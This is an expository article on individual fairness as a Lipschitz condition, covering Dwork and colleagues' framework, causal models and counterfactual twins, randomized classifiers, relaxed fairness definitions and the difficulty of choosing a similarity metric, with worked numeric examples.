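# Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition, and causal metrics as a replacement for the similarity metric

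## Classifiers, distances between people, and causal models

Individual fairness requires that automated decisions give similar outcomes to people who are similar for the task at hand. For example, two applicants with about the same ability to repay a loan should have about the same chance of getting one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) expressed this mathematically as a Lipschitz condition, under which two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between the people, a measure of how different they are for the task. The theory takes this distance as given. Later researchers have tried to build it from a model of cause and effect, so that a person is at distance zero from the person they would have been with a different race or sex. Such a distance is called a causal metric.

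### Classifiers and probabilities

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a guess about something unknown. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, uses X for the recorded facts, Y for the unknown target, and a function f for the classifier, whose guess is f(X). For a lender, X might be an applicant's income and credit history, and Y might be 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm usually selects f using past cases in which both X and Y are recorded.

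Many classifiers first compute a risk score and then compare it with a threshold. The score might be P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with the same recorded facts x for whom Y turns out to be 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 1/2, which gives the fewest errors. A lender who loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer will require a higher probability of repayment before approving a loan. Such a score describes a group of people. If it is accurate, about 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 will repay, but it doesn't identify which ones.

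Dwork and colleagues use a randomized classifier, which assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. A random draw from M(x) then determines the person's outcome. An applicant might have a 0.7 chance of admission and a 0.3 chance of rejection. These probabilities need not agree with a risk score, which estimates a fact about the applicant rather than the chance of receiving a decision.

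Randomness lets the probability of admission rise gradually with the score, so that people with similar scores get nearly equal chances. A fixed cutoff at 70 points raises that probability from 0 at 69.9 to 1 at 70.1, which is the largest possible difference in treatment for a trivial difference in score.

### Protected attributes, and what happens when they are deleted

A protected attribute, usually written A, is a characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate. United States law recognizes race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, among others. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) assume the protected attributes have already been chosen, as does most of the technical literature.

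Removing the protected attribute A from the data often fails to stop a classifier from discriminating on A, because other data encode it. Kusner and colleagues call this approach fairness through unawareness, and Dwork and colleagues call it fairness through blindness. In the simplest case, a single variable stands in for A. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts defaults from twenty years of records that don't mention skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, a classifier that uses postcode can still sort applicants by race.

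The encoding can also be spread over many facts, none of which reveals much alone. *Classification* gives the example of a visit to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is very weak evidence of gender, but a browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed measurements. The best guess of group membership is right about 54% of the time from one measurement, 84% from 100, and 98% from 400. A learning algorithm that would have used A can then reconstruct it from the rest of the record, and the resulting classifier behaves almost as if A had not been deleted.

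A model can infer race from data even when no one knows which features encode it. The study *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that deep learning models could accurately predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which is generally thought impossible for human experts. The researchers could not identify any particular image feature that explained the result.

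*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from hiring. The team wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 4,000 variants of them. The variants contained no names and differed only in the languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end, which the team chose to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Language models asked to infer the candidate's ethnicity and gender reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Languages carried nearly all the information about ethnicity. When the team removed them, the ethnicity score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.972 to 0.130. The team also had 18 models compare and score the candidates. Although qualifications were identical within each job, the models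 tended to favour the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

The recovery rates are high partly because Tan and colleagues picked markers that people would recognise. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) used a name as the only marker. They paired each of 30 anonymous German job profiles with 40 names and asked language models to write a résumé for each pairing. After they removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, a simple statistical classifier could still reliably separate the résumés written for male names from those written for female names, using small differences in the choice of formally neutral words. It was much harder to recover whether the name had been German or Turkish. The strength of the encoding therefore varies with the attribute and the data, and has to be measured case by case.

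Deleting the stand-ins as well is a problem because many of them are also relevant to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes Solon Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who point out that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are demonstrably relevant. For example, a postcode may help predict both a person's race and their risk of default.

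Deleting the protected attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who predicts accidents from the colour of a driver's car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of a certain race also like red cars, for reasons unrelated to aggression, and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer who ignores race will charge extra for red cars and so overcharge that group. An insurer who records race can adjust for the group's preference for red, which makes car colour a better indicator of aggression. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear version of the example, predicting from colour and race together is equivalent to predicting from aggression itself.

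### Distances between people

A metric is a function that gives the distance between any two members of a set. Written d(x, y), it has to meet four conditions:

- The distance is never negative.
- It is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- It is zero when x and y are the same, and only then.
- A detour never shortens the trip: d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z).

Straight-line distance on a map is a metric. A pseudometric meets the same conditions, except that two different members of the set may be at distance zero. The difference between two people's test scores is a pseudometric on people, because two people with equal scores are at distance zero however much they differ otherwise.

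Pseudometrics are the natural choice for fairness because they allow two different people to be at distance zero. A similarity metric gives the distance between two people for a given task, so two people may be very close as borrowers and far apart as heart patients. The metric should ignore differences that are irrelevant to the task, which means setting their contribution to zero. The Lipschitz condition is strictest at distance zero, where it requires two people to have exactly the same chances of each outcome.

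This literature uses the word "metric" loosely. In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues require only that the distance be non-negative and symmetric, and that each person be at distance zero from themselves, though some of their theorems assume a true metric. In *Causal Fair Metric*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023) note that their causal "metric" can be zero between different people and so does not meet the strict definition.

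### Structural causal models

The insurer's problem was to separate two reasons for owning a red car, and correlations alone do not separate them. A structural causal model does so by stating how each variable comes about. In the version that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it has three parts:

- observed variables V, such as a test score or a person's race;
- background variables U, which nobody observes and which stand for everything that the named causes leave out;
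- a set of equations F, one for each observed variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and its background variables.

One generates a population from the model by drawing random values for the background variables and then working through the equations in order, causes before effects. This requires that no variable cause itself, even indirectly. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) observe in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* that the fairness literature has kept to models without such loops, which excludes systems with feedback.

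An invented example will serve from here on. A university admits students on a test score X. Applicants differ in preparation, U, which the university cares about and cannot see. Applicants with A = 1 belong to a group whose scores some disadvantage depresses by ten points, and applicants with A = 0 do not. The equation for the score is

X = U − 10A.

The attribute A also has a trivial equation, in which its own background variable sets its value. The example is an illustration with made-up numbers and does not describe any real test or group. It has a counterpart in practice. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups (the SAT is an American entrance test).

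An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. It models someone setting a variable from outside the system, as an experimenter does when assigning a treatment. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. If the university observes a score of 70, it can infer that the applicant's preparation is 70 if A = 0 and 80 if A = 1. If a clerk instead enters 70 in every applicant's file, X = 70 replaces the equation X = U − 10A. Everyone's preparation stays the same, but the score no longer carries any information about it.

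### The counterfactual of one person

An intervention describes what would happen to a population. A counterfactual concerns a particular person whose record already exists, and asks what that record would have contained if one variable had been different. The record is evidence about the person's background variables, and the computation has to use it. Kusner and colleagues, again following Pearl, give three steps:

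1. Infer the background variables from the person's record (abduction).
2. Replace the equation for the attribute with the new value (action).
3. Recompute everything that depends on the attribute, using the changed equations and the background variables from the first step (prediction).

If several values of the background variables fit the same record, the first step gives a probability distribution over them, so the answer is also a distribution. In the admissions example, the equation has only one solution, U = X + 10A, so the answer is a single record.

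Three applicants show how this works. The university has the first two columns of numbers on file. The third comes from the causal model.

| Applicant | Group (A) | Score (X) | Preparation (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Q | 1 | 60 | 70 |
| R | 1 | 70 | 80 |

If P had belonged to the other group, P's record would have been identical to Q's. P has A = 0 and a score of 70, so P's preparation is U = 70. Changing A to 1 leaves U the same but lowers the score to 70 − 10 = 60, which gives Q's record of A = 1 and X = 60.

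Ehyaei and colleagues call the records obtained this way, one for each value of the protected attribute, a person's counterfactual twins. P's twin in the other group therefore has the same data as Q. Q is a different applicant, but the model does not distinguish Q from P's twin. Likewise, if Q had belonged to the group with A = 0, Q would have scored 70 and had the same record as P. R's twin would have scored 80, higher than the actual scores of P, Q and R.

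The third step recomputes the score because changing only A from 0 to 1 in P's file would give A = 1 and X = 70. That is R's record, so P would be compared with someone who is ten points better prepared. According to Ehyaei and colleagues, earlier research often took this shortcut and changed only the protected attribute.

Deleting A from the files does not help either. A university that sees only scores and admits everyone above 65 will take P and R and reject Q, who is as well prepared as P. Without A, the files of P and R are identical, so the university also has no way to tell them apart.

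If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores, P and R are at distance zero and P and Q are ten points apart. If it is the difference in their preparation, P and Q are at distance zero and P and R are ten points apart. Both are legitimate pseudometrics, but under the first the university must treat P and R alike, and under the second it must treat P and Q alike.

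## Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

Once someone has fixed a distance between people, the Lipschitz condition turns it into a limit on how differently a classifier may treat them. Dwork and colleagues call a randomized classifier M fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the similarity metric, and D is a second distance, this time between the two people's probability distributions over outcomes.

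The name comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so it has no jumps. Later papers often write the multiple explicitly. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2021), for example, puts L · d(x, y) on the right side of the inequality, where L is a constant. Dwork and colleagues leave L out, which loses no generality because multiplying every distance by a constant has the same effect.

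The condition must hold for every pair of people, not just on average. Protected attributes such as race or sex affect it only through the distance d, so it protects a group only as far as the chosen distance does.

### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The first is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes o, of the differences in probability:

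D(M(x), M(y)) = ½ Σ |M(x)(o) − M(y)(o)|.

With only two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between two people's chances of a yes, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) note in *Fairness Under Composition*. If one applicant has a 0.7 chance of admission and another has 0.6, the distance is 0.1. This distance cannot exceed 1, so d needs a matching scale, close to 0 for very similar people and close to 1 for very different ones. The Lipschitz condition does not directly constrain a pair whose distance under d is 1 or more.

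The second choice compares chances by their ratio. The distance is the largest value, over all outcomes, of the natural logarithm of the larger probability divided by the smaller. Two people at distance d may have chances of any outcome that differ by a factor of up to e^d, which is about 1.1 when d is 0.1 and about 20 when d is 3. This log-ratio distance has no upper limit, so d can be any number from 0 up, well below 1 for similar people and well above 1 for dissimilar people. Dwork and colleagues think this scale may be more convenient.

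The two measures disagree most about rare outcomes:

| Two people's chances of admission | Total variation | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite |

Total variation is the same in all three rows, although in the second row one person's chance is double the other's. The log ratio is never smaller than the total variation, so a classifier that passes the log-ratio test also passes the total variation test with the same d.

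The three applicants from the admissions example show how the check works. P and R scored 70 and Q scored 60. Suppose the university admits an applicant with probability X/100, where X is the score. The table compares the gaps in their admission probabilities with two possible distances: the difference in scores and the difference in preparation, each divided by 100.

| Pair | Gap in chances | Score distance | Preparation distance |
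|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| P and R | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q and R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Whether the rule is fair depends on d. It satisfies the condition under the score distance |x − x'|/100, because the gap between any two people's chances equals the distance between them. It fails under the preparation distance, because P and Q are equally well prepared but have different chances.

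Whether the rule satisfies the condition also depends on the choice of D. P's chance of rejection is 0.3 and Q's is 0.4, which gives a log ratio of 0.29, well above their score distance of 0.1. The rule would still violate the condition if all the distances were multiplied by a constant, because an applicant who scored 0 has no chance of acceptance and an applicant who scored 1 has a small one, so the log ratio of their chances is infinite.

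### Why decisions have to involve chance

If the university instead admits everyone who scores 65 or more, each applicant's chance of admission is either 0 or 1, and so is the total variation distance between any two applicants' outcome distributions. To satisfy the Lipschitz condition, a rule like this must give the same decision to any two people whose distance under the similarity metric is below 1.

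The requirement extends through chains of applicants. Under the score distance, applicants with scores of 0 and 100 are at distance 1, so the condition on that pair, taken alone, allows the university to reject one and admit the other. But an applicant with a score of 50 is at distance 0.5 from both and must get the same decision as each of them. All three must therefore get the same decision, as must anyone connected to them by a chain of distances below 1. The log ratio is stricter because it puts certain admission and certain rejection infinitely far apart, so two applicants at any finite distance cannot receive these opposite outcomes.

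Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study applicants who can change their recorded facts to get a better result. They prove that a fixed cutoff breaks the condition for every constant L when scores differ at least in proportion to those facts. The decision jumps at the cutoff, so however large L is, there are two people on opposite sides who are close enough together to violate the condition.

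A random cutoff can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If the university draws it uniformly between 0 and 100, an applicant with score X clears it with probability X/100, which is the rule checked above. Drawing it between 60 and 80 makes selection sharper, because each point in that range adds 0.05 to the chance of admission instead of 0.01. This violates the condition under the metric |x − x'|/100 but satisfies it under |x − x'|/20. Zuo and Khalili prove more generally that the condition holds if the probability density of the cutoff stays below a bound proportional to L.

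Randomizing decisions does not always satisfy the Lipschitz condition. For example, a university might admit applicants who score below 65 with probability 0.3 and all others with probability 0.7. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) shows that this kind of fixed randomization violates the condition at the threshold, where the probability of admission jumps.

The condition limits each person's chances but not how the draws for different people are related. P and R each have a 0.7 chance of admission. If the university makes a separate draw for each, they will get different decisions 42% of the time, even though their scores are identical. If it draws one cutoff for everybody, they will always get the same decision. Both procedures satisfy the condition. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that a single shared threshold fully preserves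 the fairness of the original probabilities, so that two people get different decisions only as often as the gap in their chances requires. However, a shared cutoff makes the total number of admissions less predictable. If every applicant had scored 70, it would admit all of them or none.

Wu and colleagues also mention the objection that any random classifier may give the same person different answers if it classifies them twice. And the guarantee applies only to people's chances before the draw. If the university draws a cutoff of 65, P gets in and Q does not, exactly as under the fixed rule, and Q's only gain is having had a 0.6 chance of admission beforehand.

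### Choosing among fair classifiers

A classifier that gives everyone the same chances always passes, whatever the metric. Admitting everybody is fair in this sense, and so is rejecting everybody or admitting each applicant with probability 0.3. Something else has to pick a useful classifier from the fair ones. Dwork and colleagues use a loss function, which states how costly each outcome would be for each person, from the point of view of whoever needs the decisions. The problem is then to find the probabilities that

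- minimize the expected loss, averaged over all people,
- satisfy D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, and
- form a proper probability distribution for each person.

This is a linear program because the loss and all the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities. Under total variation with two outcomes, each pair of people adds two linear inequalities, one for each direction of the gap. Under the log ratio, each probability for x may be at most e^d times the corresponding probability for y, which is also a linear constraint. Standard methods solve it in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

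A small invented case can be solved by hand. Ann, Ben and Cal apply for loans. Ann and Ben are at distance 0.2, Ben and Cal at 0.3, and Ann and Cal at 0.5. Declining Ann would cost the lender 6 in lost profit. Approving Ben would cost 2 and approving Cal would cost 3, because they are likely to default. The opposite decisions cost nothing. If a, b and c are their chances of approval, the lender wants to minimize

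6(1 − a) + 2b + 3c

subject to |a − b| ≤ 0.2, |b − c| ≤ 0.3 and |a − c| ≤ 0.5, with all three chances between 0 and 1.

The lender wants Ben's and Cal's chances as low as the Lipschitz condition allows given Ann's, so b = a − 0.2 and c = a − 0.5, as long as a is at least 0.5. Raising all three chances by 0.01 then reduces the lender's loss on Ann by 0.06 and increases its loss on the other two by 0.05, so the lender does best to keep raising them until Ann's chance reaches 1.

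| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fair classifier | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Decline everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A second lender would lose only 4 by declining Ann. Raising all three chances by 0.01 now reduces the expected loss on Ann by 0.04 but increases the expected loss on Ben and Cal by 0.05, so this lender lowers the chances until Cal's reaches 0. The best fair classifier gives Ann 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Cal 0, with a loss of 2.6. Both lenders' classifiers satisfy the Lipschitz condition under the same metric, but Ann is certain of a loan from the first lender and has an even chance with the second, because the condition limits only the differences between people's chances and the loss function determines how high those chances are overall.

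### Data owners and vendors

Dwork and colleagues treat the vendor, the company that wants the classifications, as untrusted, so a separate, trusted data owner does the classifying. The vendor can express its wishes through the loss function but cannot loosen the constraints.

*Fairness Through Awareness* takes its example from a 2010 report in *The Wall Street Journal*. An advertising network called x+1 collected data on people's browsing, location and shopping, and used it to sort them into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", had a median household income just over $50,000 and was made up of people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education. The credit card company Capital One used the groups to decide which card to offer each visitor to its website. In the paper's proposed scheme, the network would be the data owner and Capital One the vendor. The network would assign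 people to groups at random, with probabilities that satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

Capital One would still decide what to do with each group, but this cannot undo the fairness of the assignment. Under either choice of D, applying a further rule, random or not, that uses only M's outcome never increases the distance between two people's outcome distributions. So if M satisfies the condition, M followed by that rule does too. For example, suppose two people have chances of 0.5 and 0.4 of landing in a certain group, and Capital One offers its best card to 90% of that group and 20% of everyone else. Their chances of getting the offer are 0.55 and 0.48, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07.

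The guarantee depends on the vendor knowing nothing else about the person. A vendor that combines the group label with its own customer records applies different rules to different people, which the post-processing guarantee does not cover.

It also does not cover several classifiers that compete for the same person. Dwork and Ilvento consider a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods, which always wins when both bid, bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and for the second with probability 0.2. The seller's bidding can be fair if the two people differ enough as shoppers. But the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second person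 is twice as likely to see it, even though the two are at distance zero as job candidates.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any way of breaking ties. In their remedy, the website first picks one advertiser at random, using the same probabilities for every visitor, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.4.

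### Differential privacy and the cost of fairness

The log-ratio version generalizes differential privacy, which Dwork had helped develop a few years earlier as a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing much about anyone in it. A randomized answering method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. This is the Lipschitz condition with databases in place of people and d(x, y) equal to ε times the number of records that are in one database but not the other. With ε = 0.1, a single record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 11%.

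The connection let Dwork and colleagues borrow the exponential mechanism, which avoids two drawbacks of the linear program. The program grows with the number of pairs of people, which is about 500 billion for a population of a million. It also gives no general formula for how much loss the fairness condition will cause.

In the simplest setting, the mechanism replaces each person x with a randomly chosen stand-in y from the same population, and the loss is the distance d(x, y) between them. It picks y with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), so close stand-ins are the most likely. With these weights, the log ratio of two people's probabilities of getting the same stand-in can be up to twice the distance between them, because the normalizing total also depends on x. Weights of e^(−d(x, y)/2) meet the condition exactly, and the results below keep the same form.

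The quality of the stand-ins depends on the metric's doubling dimension, which is the smallest number k such that any ball (all the people within some radius of a given person) can be covered by 2^k balls of half the radius. If people differ only in a single score, k = 1, because any interval on a line can be covered by two intervals of half the size. k grows roughly in proportion to the number of independent ways people can differ.

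Dwork and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound. If people are not packed too closely together, the average distance between a person and their stand-in stays below a limit that grows at least exponentially with k but does not depend on the size of the population. The lower bound shows that there are populations with doubling dimension of order k where every classifier that satisfies the log-ratio condition has an average loss at least proportional to k.

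The second proof is a counting argument. It uses a population in which a typical person has about 4^k neighbours who are within distance k of that person but far from one another. If the average loss were small, many of these neighbours would usually get stand-ins close to themselves. By the Lipschitz condition, the original person would then have a chance of at least about e^(−k) of getting a stand-in near each of those neighbours. Since 4^k is much larger than e^k, these chances would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

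The loss from imposing fairness therefore stays manageable even for a very large population if the metric has few dimensions, but may not if it has many. The bounds describe how losses grow but leave the constants unspecified, so a lender could not use them to predict its loss under a particular metric. They also leave a wide gap between linear and exponential growth, and Dwork and colleagues list narrowing it as an open question.

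### Weaker versions of the condition

A common variant uses two thresholds. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, call a model fair if D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ δ whenever d(x, y) ≤ ε. This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy. Yurochkin and Sun show how the two definitions are related. The Lipschitz condition implies that, for every ε, people at most ε apart receive outputs at most Lε apart. Fixing one ε and setting δ = Lε gives the two-threshold version, which controls differences at a single scale.

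The change matters most for people who are very close together. Take ε = δ = 0.05, and two applicants with scores of 69.9 and 70.1 whose chances are 0.50 and 0.54. Their score distance is 0.002, so the Lipschitz condition allows a gap of only 0.002, while the two-threshold version allows the actual gap of 0.04. It would also allow that gap between two people at distance zero, such as P and Q under the preparation distance. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) adopts this version so that people with the same qualifications can receive different outcomes because of their sensitive information.

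For yes/no decisions, John and colleagues set δ to 0, so that similar people must get the same decision. They define similarity by giving each recorded fact its own tolerance. If the tolerance is unlimited for the protected attribute and zero for everything else, the test checks whether changing only the protected attribute ever changes the decision. This is the shortcut of comparing P with R instead of Q.

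Checking whether a model satisfies any of these definitions is hard because they cover every possible pair of inputs, including people who have not applied yet. John and colleagues show that finding a violation is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently) when the model is a polynomial of degree two or more. For some kinds of model, they give methods that can certify fairness correctly but may fail to reach an answer.

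Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relax the condition in another way, by tolerating some violations. They draw two people at random from the population and require

Pr[ |h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ] ≤ α,

where h(x) is the chance that x gets a yes. Small excesses of up to γ do not count as violations, and a share α of all pairs may violate the condition by any amount. Setting both to 0 makes violations vanishingly rare.

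Rothblum and Yona translate this into a statement about people. If α is 0.01, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly in comparison with more than 10% of the population. More generally, the two percentages can be any pair whose product is at least α. This protects every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody named in advance, but not individuals or small groups. In a town of 10,000 people, for example, a group of 50 is involved in just under 1% of randomly drawn pairs, so a classifier could treat all 50 arbitrarily badly and still pass with α = 0.01.

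Yurochkin and Sun bound the average change in outcomes instead. They consider replacing each person's record with another, where the average distance between old and new records is at most ε, and require that no such set of replacements change outcomes by more than δ on average. The share of people whose outcome could change by τ or more within distance ε is then at most δ/τ. If δ = 0.02, at most 10% of people could see a change of 0.2 or more within that distance.

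### From a sample to new people

The linear program assigns probabilities only to the people it was given. Dwork and colleagues point out that if these people are a sample, the classifier still has to be extended to everyone else. One way is to treat each newcomer like the nearest person in the sample. If everybody is within distance r of someone in the sample, the triangle inequality guarantees that the Lipschitz condition holds with an extra allowance of 2r. This guarantee gives very little protection to a newcomer who is unlike anyone in the sample.

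A learned rule may be fair to every pair in the training data and still be unfair to people outside it. If a minority makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including no one from that minority. A sample with no minority members can't be used to detect whether a classifier discriminates against them.

Approximate fairness does carry over from a sample to the population, because it allows violations that involve few people. Rothblum and Yona prove that if a classifier meets their condition on a large enough random sample, then with high probability it also meets the condition in the population, with slightly larger values of α and γ. This holds for classes of classifiers with limited Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the classifiers can fit random noise. The required sample size scales with the inverse square of the increase in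 each value, so halving both increases requires a sample 16 times as large.

Rothblum and Yona also show that requiring perfect fairness can make learning practically impossible. In their example, a very simple rule predicts everyone's label correctly. Under one metric, all pairs are at distance 1 and the condition has no effect. Under another, each person with a positive label has a hidden counterpart with a negative label at distance 0. The condition requires equal chances for the two, so any fair classifier is wrong half the time. They use cryptography to build the metrics so that no efficient algorithm can tell which one it has been given, even from the metric's full description. A learner that must never be unfair therefore has to behave as if hidden counterparts exist, and does little better than guessing even when there are none. As they acknowledge, the metrics are contrived, so the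 result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric but leaves open whether one exists for realistic metrics. Their approximate version of the condition allows efficient and accurate learning in the same example.

These results all assume that the learner can look up the distance between any two people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) assumes only noisy distances for a limited random sample of pairs. No such sample can guarantee fairness for every pair, since an unseen pair might be at any distance. The paper therefore chooses a collection of sets of pairs and requires that, within each set, the average gap in treatment exceed the average distance by no more than a small amount. The number of sampled distances needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the collection can be very large.

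The collection of comparison sets needs to be large, because averages over broad groups protect very little. When one group has better credit on average than another, comparing the groups only as wholes would allow a lender to favour everyone in the first, including its unqualified members, over the qualified members of the second. Detecting this requires a set containing only the qualified members of both groups.

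## Why the similarity metric is hard to choose

### Where the metric is supposed to come from

The Lipschitz condition constrains nothing until someone defines the distance between people. Dwork and colleagues would ideally like the metric to express the ground truth about how similar two people are for the task. Where this is unknown, they accept the best approximation society can agree on. Citing the political philosopher John Rawls, they assume this metric is public and open to discussion and revision. They expect that a regulator will usually impose it or a civil rights organization will propose it, but they don't explain how either would determine the distances. They call justifying the availability of a metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

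Obtaining the similarity metric has remained the main obstacle to using individual fairness. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* that this difficulty has prevented widespread adoption, even in fields that need individual fairness, such as personalized medicine. They add that deriving a metric from observed data without further context is an ill-posed problem, so the data alone do not determine a single metric.

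Many institutions already have something like a metric. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test scores. But these measures are most trustworthy for comparing members of the same group. Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can partly automate distances within a protected group or within the general population, but that comparing people across the two groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field.

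In the admissions example, Q and R each lost ten points to the same disadvantage, so the difference between their scores equals the difference in their preparation. P and Q are equally prepared, but P lost nothing and so scored ten points higher. A distortion that affects everyone in a group equally cancels out when we compare two members of the group, but not when we compare a member with someone outside it. A university could therefore study the scores within each group without discovering the ten-point loss.

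Anyone who builds a metric has to answer four questions:

- Which features of people count?
- How much does each feature count relative to the others?
- How large a gap in chances should a given distance permit?
- Does each recorded feature measure the same thing in every group?

### Which features count

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. If the metric ignores wealth, the distance between them is 0.01, and a system that gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 violates the Lipschitz condition. If the metric counts wealth as a relevant difference, the same system may pass. We can't tell from the applicants' files which metric is right, because that depends on whether it is fair for a college to consider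 family wealth.

A common shortcut is to measure similarity on every feature except the protected attribute. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes similarity this way. The resulting metric has the same weakness as fairness through blindness. If postcode encodes race, two equally reliable borrowers of different races may be far apart under the metric because they live in different places.

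Including too many features can leave the condition with no effect. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, considers records that contain an entry unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a DNA sequence. Suppose the metric puts any two different records at distance 1, and the distance between outcomes never exceeds 1, as with total variation. Then every classifier satisfies the condition, including one that openly discriminates. At the other extreme, a metric that ignores every feature puts everyone at distance zero and forces the classifier to treat all people identically.

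Nobody is likely to propose either metric, but the first shows that as a metric gives more weight to details that distinguish individuals, one can justify almost any difference in treatment by pointing to some difference between the people involved.

Räz also tests whether comparing people only by ground truth avoids the choice of features. Two job applicants with the same probability of being suitable for the job would have to receive the same prediction. But when records are detailed, hardly any two applicants have exactly the same probability, so this requirement also constrains predictions very little.

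### How much each feature counts

Suppose a college has chosen two features, grade average (from 0 to 4) and SAT score (from 400 to 1600). It still has to decide how large a difference in SAT score counts as much as a one-point difference in grade average. The usual default is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two records when each feature is an axis. For example, *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses it to find each person's 100 nearest neighbours in an audit of anonymized data.

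The exchange rate then depends on the units. In this invented example, the standard deviation is 0.4 for grades and 200 for SAT scores:

| How the college prepares the numbers | SAT points that count as much as one grade point |
|---|---|
| Leaves them unchanged | 1 |
| Divides each feature by its range | 300 |
| Divides each feature by its standard deviation | 500 |

None of these rates reflects a judgment about what matters in a student. The last one also depends on who else applies. If next year's applicants have more uniform grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2, one grade point will count as much as 1,000 SAT points, and the distance between two applicants with unchanged records will change.

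The choice of distance formula matters more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) trained decision-making agents and measured individual fairness with several formulas. The choice had a limited effect in a hiring task. It mattered more in fraud detection, where the Bray–Curtis distance, which divides the total difference between two records by their combined total, gave a different result from the others. An auditor can therefore test whether a verdict depends on the formula. But agreement among formulas does not show that they are right, because they may all use the same unsuitable features. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) concludes that choosing a metric generally requires deep knowledge of the application.

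### How large a gap a distance permits

Features and weights can determine which applicants are more alike without determining how differently a classifier may treat them. For example, the score distance |x − x'|/100 and its square root both satisfy the triangle inequality and rank all pairs of applicants in the same order. But for applicants one point apart, the first permits a gap of 0.01 in their chances of admission and the second permits 0.1. For applicants 25 points apart, the limits are 0.25 and 0.5. Two experts who agree on every comparison of the form "P is more like Q than like R" could therefore still disagree about which classifiers are fair.

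Even with the log ratio, someone still has to decide whether a ten-point difference justifies chances that differ by a factor of 1.1 or 2. Existing scores were not designed for this decision. Dwork and colleagues note that people naturally read a credit score as a measure of quality rather than similarity, and a lender can rank borrowers by it without deciding how unequal their chances should be.

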